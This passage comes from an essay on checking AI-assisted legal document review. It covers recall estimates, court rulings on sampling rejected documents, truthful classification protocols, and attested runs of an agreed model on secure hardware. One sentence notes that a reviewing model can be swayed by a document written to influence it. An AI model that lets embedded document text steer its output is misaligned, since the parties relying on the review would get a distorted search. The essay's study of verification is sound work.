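His model takes a search that has found 100,000 responsive documents and missed 25,000. He considers a topic just common enough to have had a 95% chance of turning up in the first 100,000. It would appear in about one responsive document in 33,000. The chance that it appears somewhere in the 25,000 missed documents is about 53%, so the chance that the search missed the topic and that further work could find it is

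0.05 × 0.53 ≈ 2.6%.

Roitblat also tested the idea on real text. He sorted 1,676 prejudiced remarks from social media into 100 topics and trained a classifier to find the remarks among other messages. It missed 318 of them, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. Continuous active learning gave the same result. He then took a second collection of almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories, shuffled it 2,000 times, and counted how many pages he needed each time to see every category. In 95% of the shuffles, 18.4% of the pages were enough.

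The 2.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation multiplies a 5% chance by another probability, so the result would stay below 5% even for a search that missed nearly everything. The risk is higher for rare facts. If a search has 80% recall and its misses are random, it has a 20% chance of losing a fact recorded in only one document, and an 89% chance of losing at least one of ten such facts. The experiments are better evidence, but Roitblat describes their topics as fairly broad. "Contacts with competitors" would be such a topic, while the date on which two sales directors settled a price would be too narrow.

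His argument fails against a supplier that withholds on purpose. If 30 documents mention a trade fair where the competitors met and the supplier removes all 30, recall falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the buyers lose the whole topic. Roitblat accepts that a biased search could miss some topics entirely, and that his analysis is no substitute for a good-faith search. He tested continuous active learning because it does not pick documents at random, but nobody had set it up to avoid particular documents.

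A dishonest supplier can exploit a recall target. If the target is 75%, the supplier can leave out a quarter of the responsive documents without breaking the agreement, and Guha and colleagues describe how it could try to make sure that quarter includes the most damaging ones. In a small simulation, they hid one relevant set of meeting notes among 1,329 irrelevant emails and gave the software a related email to learn from. The software misclassified the notes until about the 400th round of labelling, so a party that stopped earlier would not have found them.

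Roitblat therefore gives courts a good reason not to make an honest supplier spend heavily on raising recall from 80% to 90%, but he doesn't show that the supplier is honest. The repetition he describes can also help the buyers, because a supplier that wants to hide a fact has to find and remove every copy, reply and calendar entry that records it.

### Checking against known documents

The buyers can search what they have received for traces of what is missing. Forrest's list of clues includes:

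- gaps in the dates of one employee's emails;
- people who took part in important exchanges but whose files nobody searched;
- messages that say "see attached" with nothing attached;
- documents that appear in public filings or in another company's production but not in this one.

He expects AI to make such checks affordable for small legal teams.

Another company's production can also provide an estimate of recall. Suppose a competitor has given the buyers 200 responsive emails it exchanged with the supplier. If the supplier's production contains 150 of them, the supplier has delivered 75% of a set it did not choose. The figure covers only outside correspondence, so it reveals little about recall for documents on internal pricing decisions. And if the supplier knows which emails the competitor handed over, as a co-defendant often would, it can make sure to include them.

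Planting documents would extend the test to internal files. Before the AI runs, a neutral adds invented emails to the collection, such as a manager's note about a dinner with a rival, and later counts how many the AI selects. If it selects 80 of 100 planted emails, it finds an estimated 80% of responsive emails, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Plants are also a good defence against selective compliance. Suppose the supplier runs a narrower prompt on the three executives' files that rejects half of all responsive emails. If the neutral has put 20 plants in those files, the chance that all 20 are selected is about one in a million.

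The supplier, however, could identify every planted email in minutes by comparing the collection with its own copy of the archive. Planting therefore works only if an independent vendor holds the collection and runs the AI, or if the supplier cannot inspect the collection after the neutral has added to it. The invented emails must also be convincing, which is hard for someone who doesn't know how the supplier's staff write. And the neutral needs a complete list of them, so that no one later shows a jury a fake email.

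### What courts have ordered

The buyers can compare productions on their own, but they need the supplier's consent or a court order to sample the null set, the documents the system left out. In the summer of 2026, two magistrate judges in the Northern District of California ruled two days apart and took very different views of what a distrustful party may see.

On June 30, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, Judge Laurel Beeler refused three requests from subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional networking. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search terms over the files of 19 employees and then use a language-model tool, Relativity aiR, to classify the 204,444 documents that remained. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), the subscribers asked her to forbid LinkedIn from filtering the documents with search terms first,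 to require it to run the tool on everything, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results.

The subscribers had objected to pre-culling in principle but had not shown that any of the 25 terms was too narrow, although LinkedIn had disclosed the terms on May 15. Beeler said that showing this might have justified their concern, and she ordered the two sides to discuss the terms. She also weighed the cost. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that including all 19 employees would have required loading several terabytes into the tool. Cost is a fair objection to running the AI on every file, but a much weaker one to sampling the discarded files. A sample of 2,401 files takes about a week to read regardless of the total volume, though a vendor may have to unpack the files first.

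Beeler applied the rule against "discovery on discovery" to the elusion figures. Discovery on discovery means demanding information about how the other side searched. Such demands rarely bear on the merits of a case, so a party must first point to a specific deficiency in what it has received. The subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents LinkedIn planned to review, and she found that this was not enough to justify the demand. The existing ESI order also required LinkedIn to disclose only that it used TAR, and she treated the language model as a form of TAR.

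In *FTC v. Uber*, decided on July 2, Judge Thomas Hixson was more receptive. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of the documents they read as responsive. Uber said this was because broad search terms had caught a lot of irrelevant material, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that the reviewers were too strict. Hixson observed that there was "no real way to answer that question without data" and ordered Uber to hand over 300 random non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set.

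Uber had argued that these documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that by this reasoning the responsive documents would be work product too, and no one would ever have to produce anything. He relied on *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), in which the court also ordered a sample of 300. But he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was 11 days away.

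A sample of 300 documents is enough to expose a systematic misreading. If 5% of the rejections by Uber's reviewers were wrong, the FTC would expect to find about 15 mistakes in the sample. The sample does not test recall, however, because it comes from the seed set, whose labels first trained the software, and the finished model may have made other mistakes. Uber had suggested sampling the model's output instead, but Hixson preferred the seed set, partly because Uber could deliver that sample before the deadline.

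The strength of the evidence doesn't easily explain why the two rulings differ. The FTC relied on a low rate of responsive documents and a low projected total, and Uber had an innocent explanation for both. The subscribers also relied on a low total. Hixson thought an ambiguous number justified looking at some documents, while Beeler dismissed the inference from one as speculation. It probably also mattered that the FTC asked for documents it could judge for itself, while the subscribers wanted LinkedIn's own statistics, which their ESI order did not require LinkedIn to provide.

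### Whether suspicion should come first

Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, defend Beeler's approach. They argue that a well-designed review has quality checks at every stage, so one statistic taken out of context is weak evidence about the whole, and that an opponent should have to demonstrate a deficiency before it may audit the method. There is also a practical case for this approach, since lawyers who are allowed to question every step of a search can make discovery about the search more expensive than the search itself. A party with a weak case may want to drive up the cost.

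An obvious objection is that this requirement is circular. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the producing party has the data to measure elusion, yet the requesting party must find a gap before it can see the measurement. Beeler's rule works fairly well for search terms, because an opponent can read the list and notice that "rival" is missing, but it works badly for a language model, because the opponent can't see the model's mistakes without the rejected documents.

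Sometimes an opponent does find a lead. In *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE* (2018), the maker of a news app accused a publisher of copying the app. The app maker had learned that the code name "Ajax" appeared in documents the defendants had not reviewed. The defendants replied that the name referred only to the legal dispute and that their own sample confirmed this, but they did not say how large the sample was or whether it was random. According to CloudNine's *Court Orders Defendants to Sample Disputed Documents to Help Settle Dispute*, Beeler gave them a week to review a random sample, produce any responsive documents and report what share of the sample was responsive. The order was precise and cheap to carry out, but it depended on the app maker having discovered the code name.

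Other judges have required validation without first asking for a lead to missing documents. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the defendants wanted the plaintiffs to identify missing categories of documents before any further search, but the court ordered the random sample of the null set that the plaintiffs had requested. On July 10, 2026, ten days after *Schulte*, Judge John Bates required validation in a case about kickbacks in the administration of class-action settlements. His reason, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026), was that without it "discovery would be a black box". He also allowed TAR only under a protocol that the parties had agreed on in advance.

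The objections to discovery on discovery are strong against open-ended questioning but weak against a fixed sample. Labelling a sample of 2,401 documents takes one lawyer a week, has a definite end and involves no accusation against anyone. A better rule would make such a sample routine, with an outside or shared labeller, and still require a specific deficiency for anything more intrusive. Until courts adopt such a rule, the parties can write the sample into their ESI protocol. The protocol should also require the supplier to lodge a complete list of its collected files before anyone draws the sample, because the sample cannot include documents already removed from the collection.

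## Protocols that work even if the document holder lies

A random sample can show that a supplier has misread a request, but it will almost certainly miss one hidden email among 950,000 rejected documents. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* proposes a stricter method, the critical points protocol. If its assumptions hold, the requesting party receives every responsive document even when the holder lies, and the holder can never keep more documents private by lying. This guarantee is mathematical and does not depend on the threat of sanctions. However, the assumptions are demanding and suit older classifiers much better than a language model that follows a prompt.

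### How the critical points protocol works

The protocol has three parties. Alice holds the documents, like the supplier in the price-fixing case, and Bob has requested them, like the buyers. Trent is a trusted third party, perhaps the court system or the company that already hosts Alice's email. Alice and Bob can each read a document and decide whether it is responsive, while Trent only does calculations.

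Software first turns each document into a list of numbers, which are its coordinates in space. A linear classifier then divides the space with a flat boundary and labels every document on one side responsive. The label of document x is the sign of d·x − c, where d is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and c sets the boundary's position. The protocol assumes that some linear classifier labels every document correctly.

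Bob doesn't know which classifier is correct. After he has confirmed the labels of a few documents, there may still be many classifiers that agree with all those labels, called consistent classifiers. The leak operator lists every document that at least one consistent classifier would mark responsive, along with the non-responsive documents that Bob has already confirmed.

A critical point is a document that Alice labels non-responsive but that could be responsive even if all her other labels were right, because a linear classifier would still fit the labels if this one were changed. Bob has to read it himself, because its label can't be inferred from the other documents.

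The protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice gives Trent all her documents and marks those she claims are responsive.
2. Trent checks whether any linear classifier fits her labels. If none does, he sends everything to Bob and the protocol ends.
3. Otherwise, Trent finds the critical points and sends them to Bob with the documents that Alice marked responsive.
4. Bob labels what he has received, and the court settles any disagreement.
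5. Trent applies the leak operator to the corrected labels and sends Bob every document on the resulting list.

### Ten documents on a line

Suppose Alice has ten documents, numbered 1 to 10 along a line, and documents 7 to 10 are responsive. A classifier is then a cut on the line.

If Alice truthfully marks documents 7 to 10 as responsive, the only critical point is 6. A cut between 5 and 6 would make 6 responsive and leave her other labels unchanged, but no cut can make 3 responsive without also making 4, 5 and 6 responsive. Bob reads 6 and agrees that it is non-responsive. The cut must therefore lie between 6 and 7, so 1 to 5 are also non-responsive, and Bob never sees them.

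If Alice marks only 9 and 10 as responsive, the critical point is 8. Bob reads it and finds it responsive, and the court agrees. Now 8, 9 and 10 are confirmed as responsive, but no document is confirmed as non-responsive. The cut could be anywhere below 8, even below 1, so the leak operator lists all ten documents and Bob receives them.

Alice does no better with other false claims:

| Alice marks as responsive | What happens | Bob ends up with |
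|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 (the truth) | Bob checks 6 and agrees | 6 to 10 |
| 9 and 10 | Bob checks 8 and finds the lie | All ten |
| 7, 9 and 10 | No cut fits these labels | All ten |
| Nothing | Bob checks 1 and 10 and finds that 10 is responsive | All ten |
| 6 to 10 | Bob checks 5, and the court rules that 6 is non-responsive | 5 to 10 |

The last row shows that claiming too much also costs Alice something, since Bob sees 5 as well as 6.

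### Why lying does not help

When a linear classifier fits the true labels, the protocol has four properties:

- It is correct, because Bob receives every responsive document whatever Alice claims.
- It is minimal, because if Alice is honest, no other correct protocol would show Bob fewer non-responsive documents.
- It is efficient, because Trent only has to solve ordinary linear classification problems, roughly one per document.
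- It is truthful, which means that Alice's best strategy is to report the labels honestly.

Correctness is the easiest property to prove. The court has corrected any wrong labels among the documents that Bob checked, so the true classifier is always one of the consistent ones. That classifier marks every responsive document as responsive, so the leak operator must list them all.

The protocol is minimal because any protocol that did not show Bob document 6 would be incorrect. Such a protocol would have shown Bob exactly the same documents if 6 had been responsive and Alice had lied about it, so it would have withheld a responsive document.

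The hardest step is to prove that Bob needs to see only the critical points. On the line, if 6 is non-responsive, so is everything to its left. With more dimensions, the critical points are the corners of a region that contains all the other non-responsive documents. Any flat boundary that put one of those documents on the responsive side would also put at least one corner there, but Bob has already confirmed that every corner is non-responsive.

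Truthfulness then follows, because Alice can't improve on the honest result by concealing responsive documents. Each one that Bob confirms rules out some classifiers, so concealing one can only leave the leak operator's list unchanged or make it longer. The list also always includes the true critical points.

Gibbard's pessimistic theorem about honest instructions, discussed earlier, concerns preferences, which nobody can check. Here Alice reports facts about documents, and Bob and the court can check the few that matter. The paper also proves a revelation principle. If another protocol gave Alice a reason to lie, Trent could build her best lie into the procedure, and she could then report honestly and get the same result. A designer therefore loses nothing by considering only truthful protocols.

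Alice's lawyers can't label a million documents by hand, so the paper suggests running the protocol on a random sample. Bob trains a classifier on the documents he receives, and Trent checks that it fits the confirmed labels before applying it to the whole archive. If Bob uses a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest documents on either side, he gets exactly the classifier he would have got from the full labelled sample, because the non-responsive documents he hasn't seen are too far from the boundary to affect it. Alice's lies therefore can't distort the classifier, but even a classifier trained on an honest sample can make mistakes on the rest of the archive.

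### When one document is out of place

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a linear classifier fits. Suppose document 2 is also responsive, but the software has placed it among the irrelevant ones because it is an email written in code words. If Alice truthfully marks 2 and 7 to 10, no cut fits her labels and Trent sends Bob everything. If she leaves out 2, Bob checks only 6, agrees with her, and never finds the most damaging email. By lying, Alice discloses one non-responsive document instead of five.

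*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) deals with such archives by adding a label check to continuous active learning. In each round, Trent scores the unlabelled documents with a linear classifier and picks the 1,000 with the highest scores. The scores arrange this batch along a line, even though the classifier may use hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Alice labels the whole batch. Trent then finds the cut-off score that best fits her labels, and sends Bob every document that scores above it or that she marked responsive.

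Trent also samples the documents below the cut-off, starting with the highest score. He sends the i-th one to Bob with probability c/i, or with certainty if c/i is more than 1, where

c = (2 + 2e/k) × ln(1/δ).

Here e is the number of Alice's labels that the best cut-off gets wrong, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a substantial lie. The tolerance k sets how many extra errors count as substantial, so a higher k protects more of Alice's documents but weakens the guarantee.

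In the experiments, δ was 0.01 and k was 1. If the cut-off fits Alice's labels perfectly, c is about 9.2. Bob sees the first nine documents below the cut-off and has about a 9% chance of seeing the 100th and a 1% chance of seeing the 900th. Out of 950 documents, he would see about 51. If the cut-off gets ten labels wrong, c rises to about 101 and he would see about 330.

Trent samples most heavily just below the cut-off because a large lie shows up there. If Alice hides a group of responsive documents, the best cut-off for her labels moves up, and the hidden documents become among the most likely to be sampled. If Bob finds one and the court agrees with him, Trent sends him the entire batch.

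In a more lenient version, Alice reports only a cut-off and does not have to label everything below it. When Bob finds a responsive document below the cut-off, Trent restarts the sampling probabilities from 1 and continues. He reveals the rest of the batch only when the documents Bob finds show that Alice's cut-off was not the best one.

### The tests on TREC data

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on 723,537 documents from the 2009 legal track of TREC, a public evaluation of search technology. One request, about prepaid transactions, had 2,154 responsive documents, and the other, about transactions described as meeting certain accounting standards, had 8,734. Each test ran for up to 30 rounds, so Alice reviewed up to 30,000 documents. The baseline was for Alice to show Bob every document she reviewed, which would also prevent her from hiding any of them.

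With the stricter version, recall was the same as the baseline and Bob saw up to 50% fewer non-responsive documents. With the more lenient version, he saw up to 75% fewer, and recall was at most 10% lower.

Dong and colleagues simulated an Alice who always told the truth, giving correct labels in the stricter version and the best cut-off in the other. Their tests therefore measure how much privacy an honest company would lose, not how often the protocol catches a dishonest one. That loss is large. In 30 rounds on the prepaid transactions, Alice would review at least 27,846 non-responsive documents, and even if 75% of them were kept from Bob, he would see about 7,000. Under ordinary TAR he would see none of them, but he would have to trust Alice's lawyers.

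The protection against lies comes from proofs, and these cover one batch arranged on a line. For the stricter version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

recall ≥ 1 − (e* + k − 1) ÷ (number of responsive documents),

where e* is the number of documents that the best cut-off gets wrong under the true labels. If a batch contains 50 responsive documents and the best cut-off gets five wrong, recall in that batch is at least 90% with 99% probability. For the lenient version, the guarantee is weaker, because the loss can be three times e*. Dong and colleagues have no theorem for a full search of 30 rounds. They do have one for many dimensions, but it requires Trent to find all the best linear classifiers, which computer scientists believe is impractical for data that no linear classifier fits, and it adds a condition on how Alice's labels relate to the true ones.

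Even within one batch, Alice can still hide a few documents. Dong and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about what she values, her best strategy is to be nearly truthful, but they acknowledge that she may hide responsive documents far below the cut-off with little risk. If the email in code words is the 900th document below the cut-off, Bob has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If its score is so low that Trent never selects it for a batch, nobody labels it. The protocol is therefore good at stopping Alice from hiding a whole category of evidence but gives little protection against the loss of one unusual email.

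### Extending the protocol to other classifiers

Requiring a linear boundary is a strong restriction. *Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure* (Bhandari and Shan, 2025) allows any agreed family of classifiers instead, but the 2022 definition of a critical point can fail for such families. Suppose there are only two possible rules, one selecting documents 7 to 10 and the other selecting 5 to 10, and Alice claims the first is right. Neither document 5 nor document 6 is a critical point, because no rule adds just one of them, so Bob can't tell whether Alice has hidden both.

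They solve this by going through the non-responsive documents one at a time and dropping each one that the remaining ones make redundant. In the example, Trent drops documents 1 to 5 and keeps 6. If Bob confirms that 6 is non-responsive, the second rule must be wrong.

How many documents Bob has to see depends on what Bhandari and Shan call the Leave-One-Out dimension. This is the size of the largest group of documents in which the family can mark any single one responsive and the rest non-responsive. For cuts on a line it is 2, because a cut can isolate the document at either end of a group but not one in the middle. If this dimension is k, an honest Alice reveals at most k non-responsive documents, and in the worst case any protocol with perfect recall must reveal at least k − 1.

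For linear classifiers in many dimensions, the number of non-responsive documents Bob needs to see depends on the margin γ, the smallest distance from any document to the boundary as a share of that document's distance from the origin. If γ is above 1/3, Bob never needs to see more than (2 + 2γ) ÷ (3γ − 1) of them, however large the archive is. For a margin of 0.5, the limit is six. At exactly 1/3, the worst-case number grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and below 1/3 it grows exponentially. Real archives probably fall below 1/3, since an email that passes on a rival's secret price will be very similar to one that quotes a published price.

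Bhandari and Shan also soften the penalty for mistakes. Under the strict protocols, one wrong label can expose a whole batch or archive, even if the error was accidental. In their gradual version, Alice corrects the label and the protocol runs again until Bob finds no more errors. The number of non-responsive documents she reveals grows with the number of errors he finds.

This is fairer to an honest company, but it removes much of the deterrent. In the ten-document example, suppose again that Alice marks only 9 and 10. Bob finds 8 in the first run and 7 in the second, and confirms in the third that 6 is non-responsive. Alice has then revealed one non-responsive document, the same as if she had told the truth. If Bob had misread 8, she would have got away with the lie. Bhandari and Shan's theorem for the gradual version covers recall and disclosure but not truthfulness, so a court using that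 version would probably need to add a penalty, such as making Alice pay for each extra run.

### What the protocols take for granted

**Trent receives every document.** *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* argues that this requirement is easier to enforce than the usual duty to hand over the responsive documents, because Alice can't excuse a missing document by saying she thought it was irrelevant. But if she deletes 7 and 8 before she sends the archive, she can mark 9 and 10, Bob will confirm 6, and every check on the search will succeed even though the archive is incomplete.

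The law may also prevent the holder from sharing everything. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes *Cahoo*, a lawsuit involving MiDAS, Michigan's software for unemployment claims. The state agency relied on a confidentiality statute and a federal regulation to withhold individual claimants' files and a list of about 44,000 affected people. A court could order a holder to give such files only to Trent, but it would first have to decide whether the law allows even that. The court may also need technical help to judge whether a holder is telling the truth when it says it can't export its data.

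The theorems assume that every document is either responsive or non-responsive, and that the court can settle every disputed label. But if Alice and Bob disagree as often as the readers in the Redgrave comparison did, the court might have to rule on thousands of documents, and a strict protocol would treat Alice's honest interpretation as a lie. The parties still need a joint specification that clearly defines "responsive", because the protocols can only enforce a definition the parties already have.

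**The positions of the documents are fixed.** Changing the software that turns documents into numbers changes which documents are critical. If Alice could choose that software after reading her files, she could search for a version that puts an awkward email deep among the irrelevant ones. Both sides should therefore agree on the software before she labels anything, and Trent should run it.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Dong and colleagues found a much faster way to compute critical points, but the TREC data still had too many dimensions for it. They instead ran the critical points protocol on artificial data with 100 dimensions, and it revealed about 7% of the non-responsive points. If the same share applied to the supplier's archive, an honest supplier would reveal about 67,000 non-responsive documents.

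### Verifying a classifier with independent data

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. For example, a company claims to have trained a good classifier, and a customer wants to check the claim with less data than it would take to train one. If a perfect classifier exists, the customer can test the company's classifier on a modest random sample. Otherwise, the customer also needs to know how good the best possible classifier would be, since an error rate of 15% could be excellent for one task and poor for another.

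The company can help the customer verify that its classifier is close to the best, without the customer having to trust the company. Goldwasser and colleagues found one family of classifiers for which verification needs far fewer examples than learning, and another for which it needs almost as many. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2026) proves a general limit on how many examples verification can save.

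In PAC verification, the customer can collect labelled examples independently. Bob can't, because Alice has all the documents. If Trent drew random documents for him to label, Bob could test Alice's classifier in a similar way, but this would be much like elusion sampling and would reveal mostly non-responsive documents. Unlike the critical points protocol, though, elusion sampling works whatever kind of classifier produced the labels.

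### Why the guarantee does not extend to prompts

Hartline and colleagues, two of whom helped design these protocols, expect generative AI to supplement continuous active learning rather than replace it. If they are right, lawyers will keep using classifiers that the protocols can handle. But in LinkedIn's case, a language model was already classifying documents as responsive or not.

The critical points protocol works because a linear classifier can divide the documents only in certain ways. No cut that keeps 7 to 10 responsive can add 3 without also adding 6, so once Bob knows that 6 is non-responsive, he knows that 3 is too. A prompt, however, could select all of Alice's responsive documents plus any one document she calls non-responsive, if necessary by describing that document in detail. Bob therefore cannot infer one document's label from another's. Every non-responsive document becomes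 critical, and in the price-fixing case he would have to read all 960,000.

Trent also couldn't do the calculations. With a linear classifier, he can solve a standard optimisation problem to check whether any boundary fits a set of labels. But he can't test every possible prompt, and the same prompt may give different labels each time the model runs.

One remedy is to limit the choice of prompts. Suppose the parties agree on 20 prompts, an exact model version and settings that make its answers repeatable, and Trent runs every prompt on every document. If one of the 20 gives exactly the right labels, Bhandari and Shan's theorem implies that an honest Alice would reveal at most 19 non-responsive documents, because Bob needs at most one such document to rule out each of the other prompts.

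In practice, none of the 20 will be exactly right. If the buyers' "competitors' prices" prompt selects everything the supplier's "agreement" prompt does plus 71,000 more documents, Trent would test the supplier's choice by showing Bob one of those 71,000. Only 13,000 of them are responsive, so a document picked at random has an 82% chance of being non-responsive, in which case Trent would reject the buyers' prompt even though its recall is more than twice that of the supplier's.

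Bhandari and Shan have a version that allows for errors, but it needs a very accurate prompt. The AI system in the running example makes 26,000 errors: it misses 8,000 responsive documents and wrongly selects 18,000 non-responsive ones. If that were the best of the 20 prompts, the protocol would guarantee a recall of only 1 − 26,000 ÷ 40,000, or 35%, and the limit on non-responsive documents revealed would be above 500,000.

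A more promising approach is to use the model only to rank the documents. The two sides would agree on a prompt that scores each document, and Trent would run it once and lock the scores. Dong and colleagues' theorem would apply however the scores were produced, because they place all the documents on a line. Alice would then label the documents, probably using her own software, and Bob would check her labels as before. If the best cut-off misclassified only 400 of the million documents and the parties set k to 400, recall would be at least 98% with 99% probability. An honest Alice could expect to reveal at most about 650 non-responsive documents.

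With 26,000 errors, this guarantee also falls to 35% at best, so the wording of the prompt would still matter. A biased prompt could no longer remove documents directly, but it would mix responsive documents in with the non-responsive ones, where Alice could hide them more easily. The penalty would need to be gradual, because under the strict rule a single mistaken label could expose the whole archive. Dong and colleagues left the use of language models in their protocols to future work.

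*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* also considered a simpler design, in which Bob gives Trent a classifier to apply to Alice's documents, but rejected it because Bob could not build a classifier without seeing those documents. That objection is weaker now that Bob can describe what he wants in a prompt. He could still write a prompt that extracts Alice's trade secrets, a danger that Bhandari and Shan point out for classifiers. But if both sides write the prompt together and Trent runs it, Alice has no labels to lie about and Bob can't widen the search alone. The parties would give up the mathematical guarantee and would have to sample the rejected documents to find out what the prompt missed. Both would also have to trust Trent to run the model exactly as agreed.

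## Running the shared system where neither side controls it

A court could appoint a person to act as Trent, but few discovery masters can run a language model on a million documents. Either side may also suspect that an outside vendor favours the client who pays it. A machine can do most of the job instead. The two sides lock the agreed model, prompt and documents, run the model on hardware that neither can interfere with, and receive a signed record of what ran.

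### From an agreed prompt to a signed result

The parties first fix everything that could affect the result. They compute a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), of the prompt and settings, and of every document. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the prompt gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The supplier can publish its documents' fingerprints without revealing their contents, but it should add random characters to each document first. Otherwise the buyers could guess the text of a short email, compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

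The supplier can use a Merkle tree to reduce a million fingerprints to one. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, is left. Changing, adding or removing any document would change the root. To prove that an email was in the locked collection, the supplier shows the buyers the email, its random characters and about 20 intermediate fingerprints (2²⁰ is just over a million), and the buyers recompute the root.

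The shared system runs in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program so that even the machine's owner cannot see or change what happens inside. The processor encrypts the program's memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make chips with this feature, and the large cloud companies rent them out.

Before the supplier sends any documents, both sides ask the machine for an attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of exactly which program it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give its basic form:

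attestation = Sign(hash of the program, nonce).

The chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Each side compares the signed hash with the hash of the program it approved. If the hashes match, the supplier sends its documents encrypted so that only the isolated program can decrypt them. Each side also needs an expert to read the program's code beforehand, because a matching hash shows only that this is the approved program.

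Duddu and He extend attestation to the content of the run. Their system signs a hash of the model, then a hash of the inputs, and then a statement that ties both to the prompt and the output. In the price-fixing case, this last statement would certify that the agreed model read the locked documents under the agreed prompt and produced a particular list of responsive documents. The supplier could no longer secretly run a narrower prompt on three executives' files, because the record for those files would not match the agreed prompt.

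The program then releases only the agreed output and erases everything else, including the decrypted documents and any notes the model made. It could send the selected documents to the supplier's lawyers for a privilege check while sending the buyers a list of the documents' fingerprints. If the list has 50,000 entries and the lawyers hand over 48,000 documents, the buyers can ask why each of the other 2,000 was withheld.

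Isolation also makes it practical to plant test documents. A neutral can encrypt its invented emails and send them to the program separately, after the supplier has locked its collection. The supplier cannot look for them because it cannot read the program's memory.

### What an attestation leaves open

If the hardware is sound, an attestation proves which instructions ran on which inputs and what came out, but not that the instructions were fair or the inputs complete. If the buyers had accepted the supplier's "agreement" prompt, the hardware would have signed a valid record of a search that found 22.5% of the responsive documents. It would also have signed a valid record if the supplier had deleted 10,000 emails before computing the fingerprints.

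The fingerprints can still expose such a deletion later. For example, a competitor might give the buyers an email it sent to the supplier. If the supplier cannot show that its copy was in the locked collection, the buyers can point to the kind of specific deficiency that Judge Beeler required in the LinkedIn case.

An attestation also doesn't show that the model followed the prompt. The hardware will sign the result even if the model misread an instruction, ignored part of it, or was swayed by a document written to influence it. The parties therefore still have to sample the null set.

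A model's answers can vary from run to run, so a supplier that could start the program itself might run the review ten times and submit the record it liked best. The attestation for that record would still be genuine. A neutral host should start the run, and the parties should agree in advance which run counts. They can also fix the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Repeated runs should then give nearly the same result, although small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can still change a few answers.

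### A model as the trusted third party

In January 2025, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model could itself be the trusted third party. They start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model and a prompt to identify the larger number. They also agree that each input must be a whole number and that the model can output only "first" or "second". The model then compares the two figures and keeps no record of them.

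Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for such a system:

- **Statelessness.** The model must not remember or learn anything from the data, so that one party's secrets cannot leak into a later run.
- **Control of information flow.** The paths by which data enters and leaves must be explicit and fixed, and the parties must be able to verify that the system uses the right model, prompt and limits.
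- **Trustworthiness and capability.** The model must be good enough at the task and behave as all the parties expect.

In an extreme version, they imagine a chip with an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. The chip can output only a number from 1 to 10.

The more practical examples from Shumailov and colleagues need a model because the data is too messy for an ordinary program. Research groups could submit their project lists and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator and a business could approve one prompt for checking whether the business stores customers' data unsafely. A landlord could have a model watch a tenant's security recordings each evening and report only severe damage. A public model could also inspect a vendor's secret code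 during attestation and report whether the code breaks any of the user's rules, though Shumailov and colleagues call this only a "soft guarantee".

A yes-or-no answer protects the data holder well because it reveals very little, however many files the model reads. A document review protects the supplier less because its output is 50,000 complete documents. The supplier's privacy then depends mainly on how precise the prompt is.

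Secure multi-party computation already lets parties compute a joint answer without a trusted third party or special hardware. Its guarantees are mathematical, but it is extremely slow for language models. Duddu and He cite a system that needs about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) with a fairly small model. At that speed, a one-token verdict on each of the supplier's million documents would take more than nine years. By contrast, in the benchmarks they cite, a trusted execution environment causes a slowdown of less than 7%.

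Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A prompt in ordinary language does not define an exact mathematical function, so nobody can prove that the model computed it correctly. In an early test, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks whose points each had one of three colours, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time. It is long outdated, but they also noticed that it was better at writing code for the check than at doing the check. The parties should therefore leave tasks like counting documents and comparing dates to ordinary code.

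Full attestation requires the parties to see the model and all the code around it, which rules out most commercial models. A developer could instead keep the model secret and let the hardware sign its fingerprint. The buyers and the supplier could then check that the model stayed the same throughout the review, but they would have to trust the developer about how it was trained.

### Trusted model environments in practice

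Duddu and He built a working version of the idea, a trusted model environment, in 2026. They required it to do the task well, keep the computation and the sensitive inputs confidential, preserve the model's other abilities, produce evidence that the parties can verify, add little overhead, and serve many parties.

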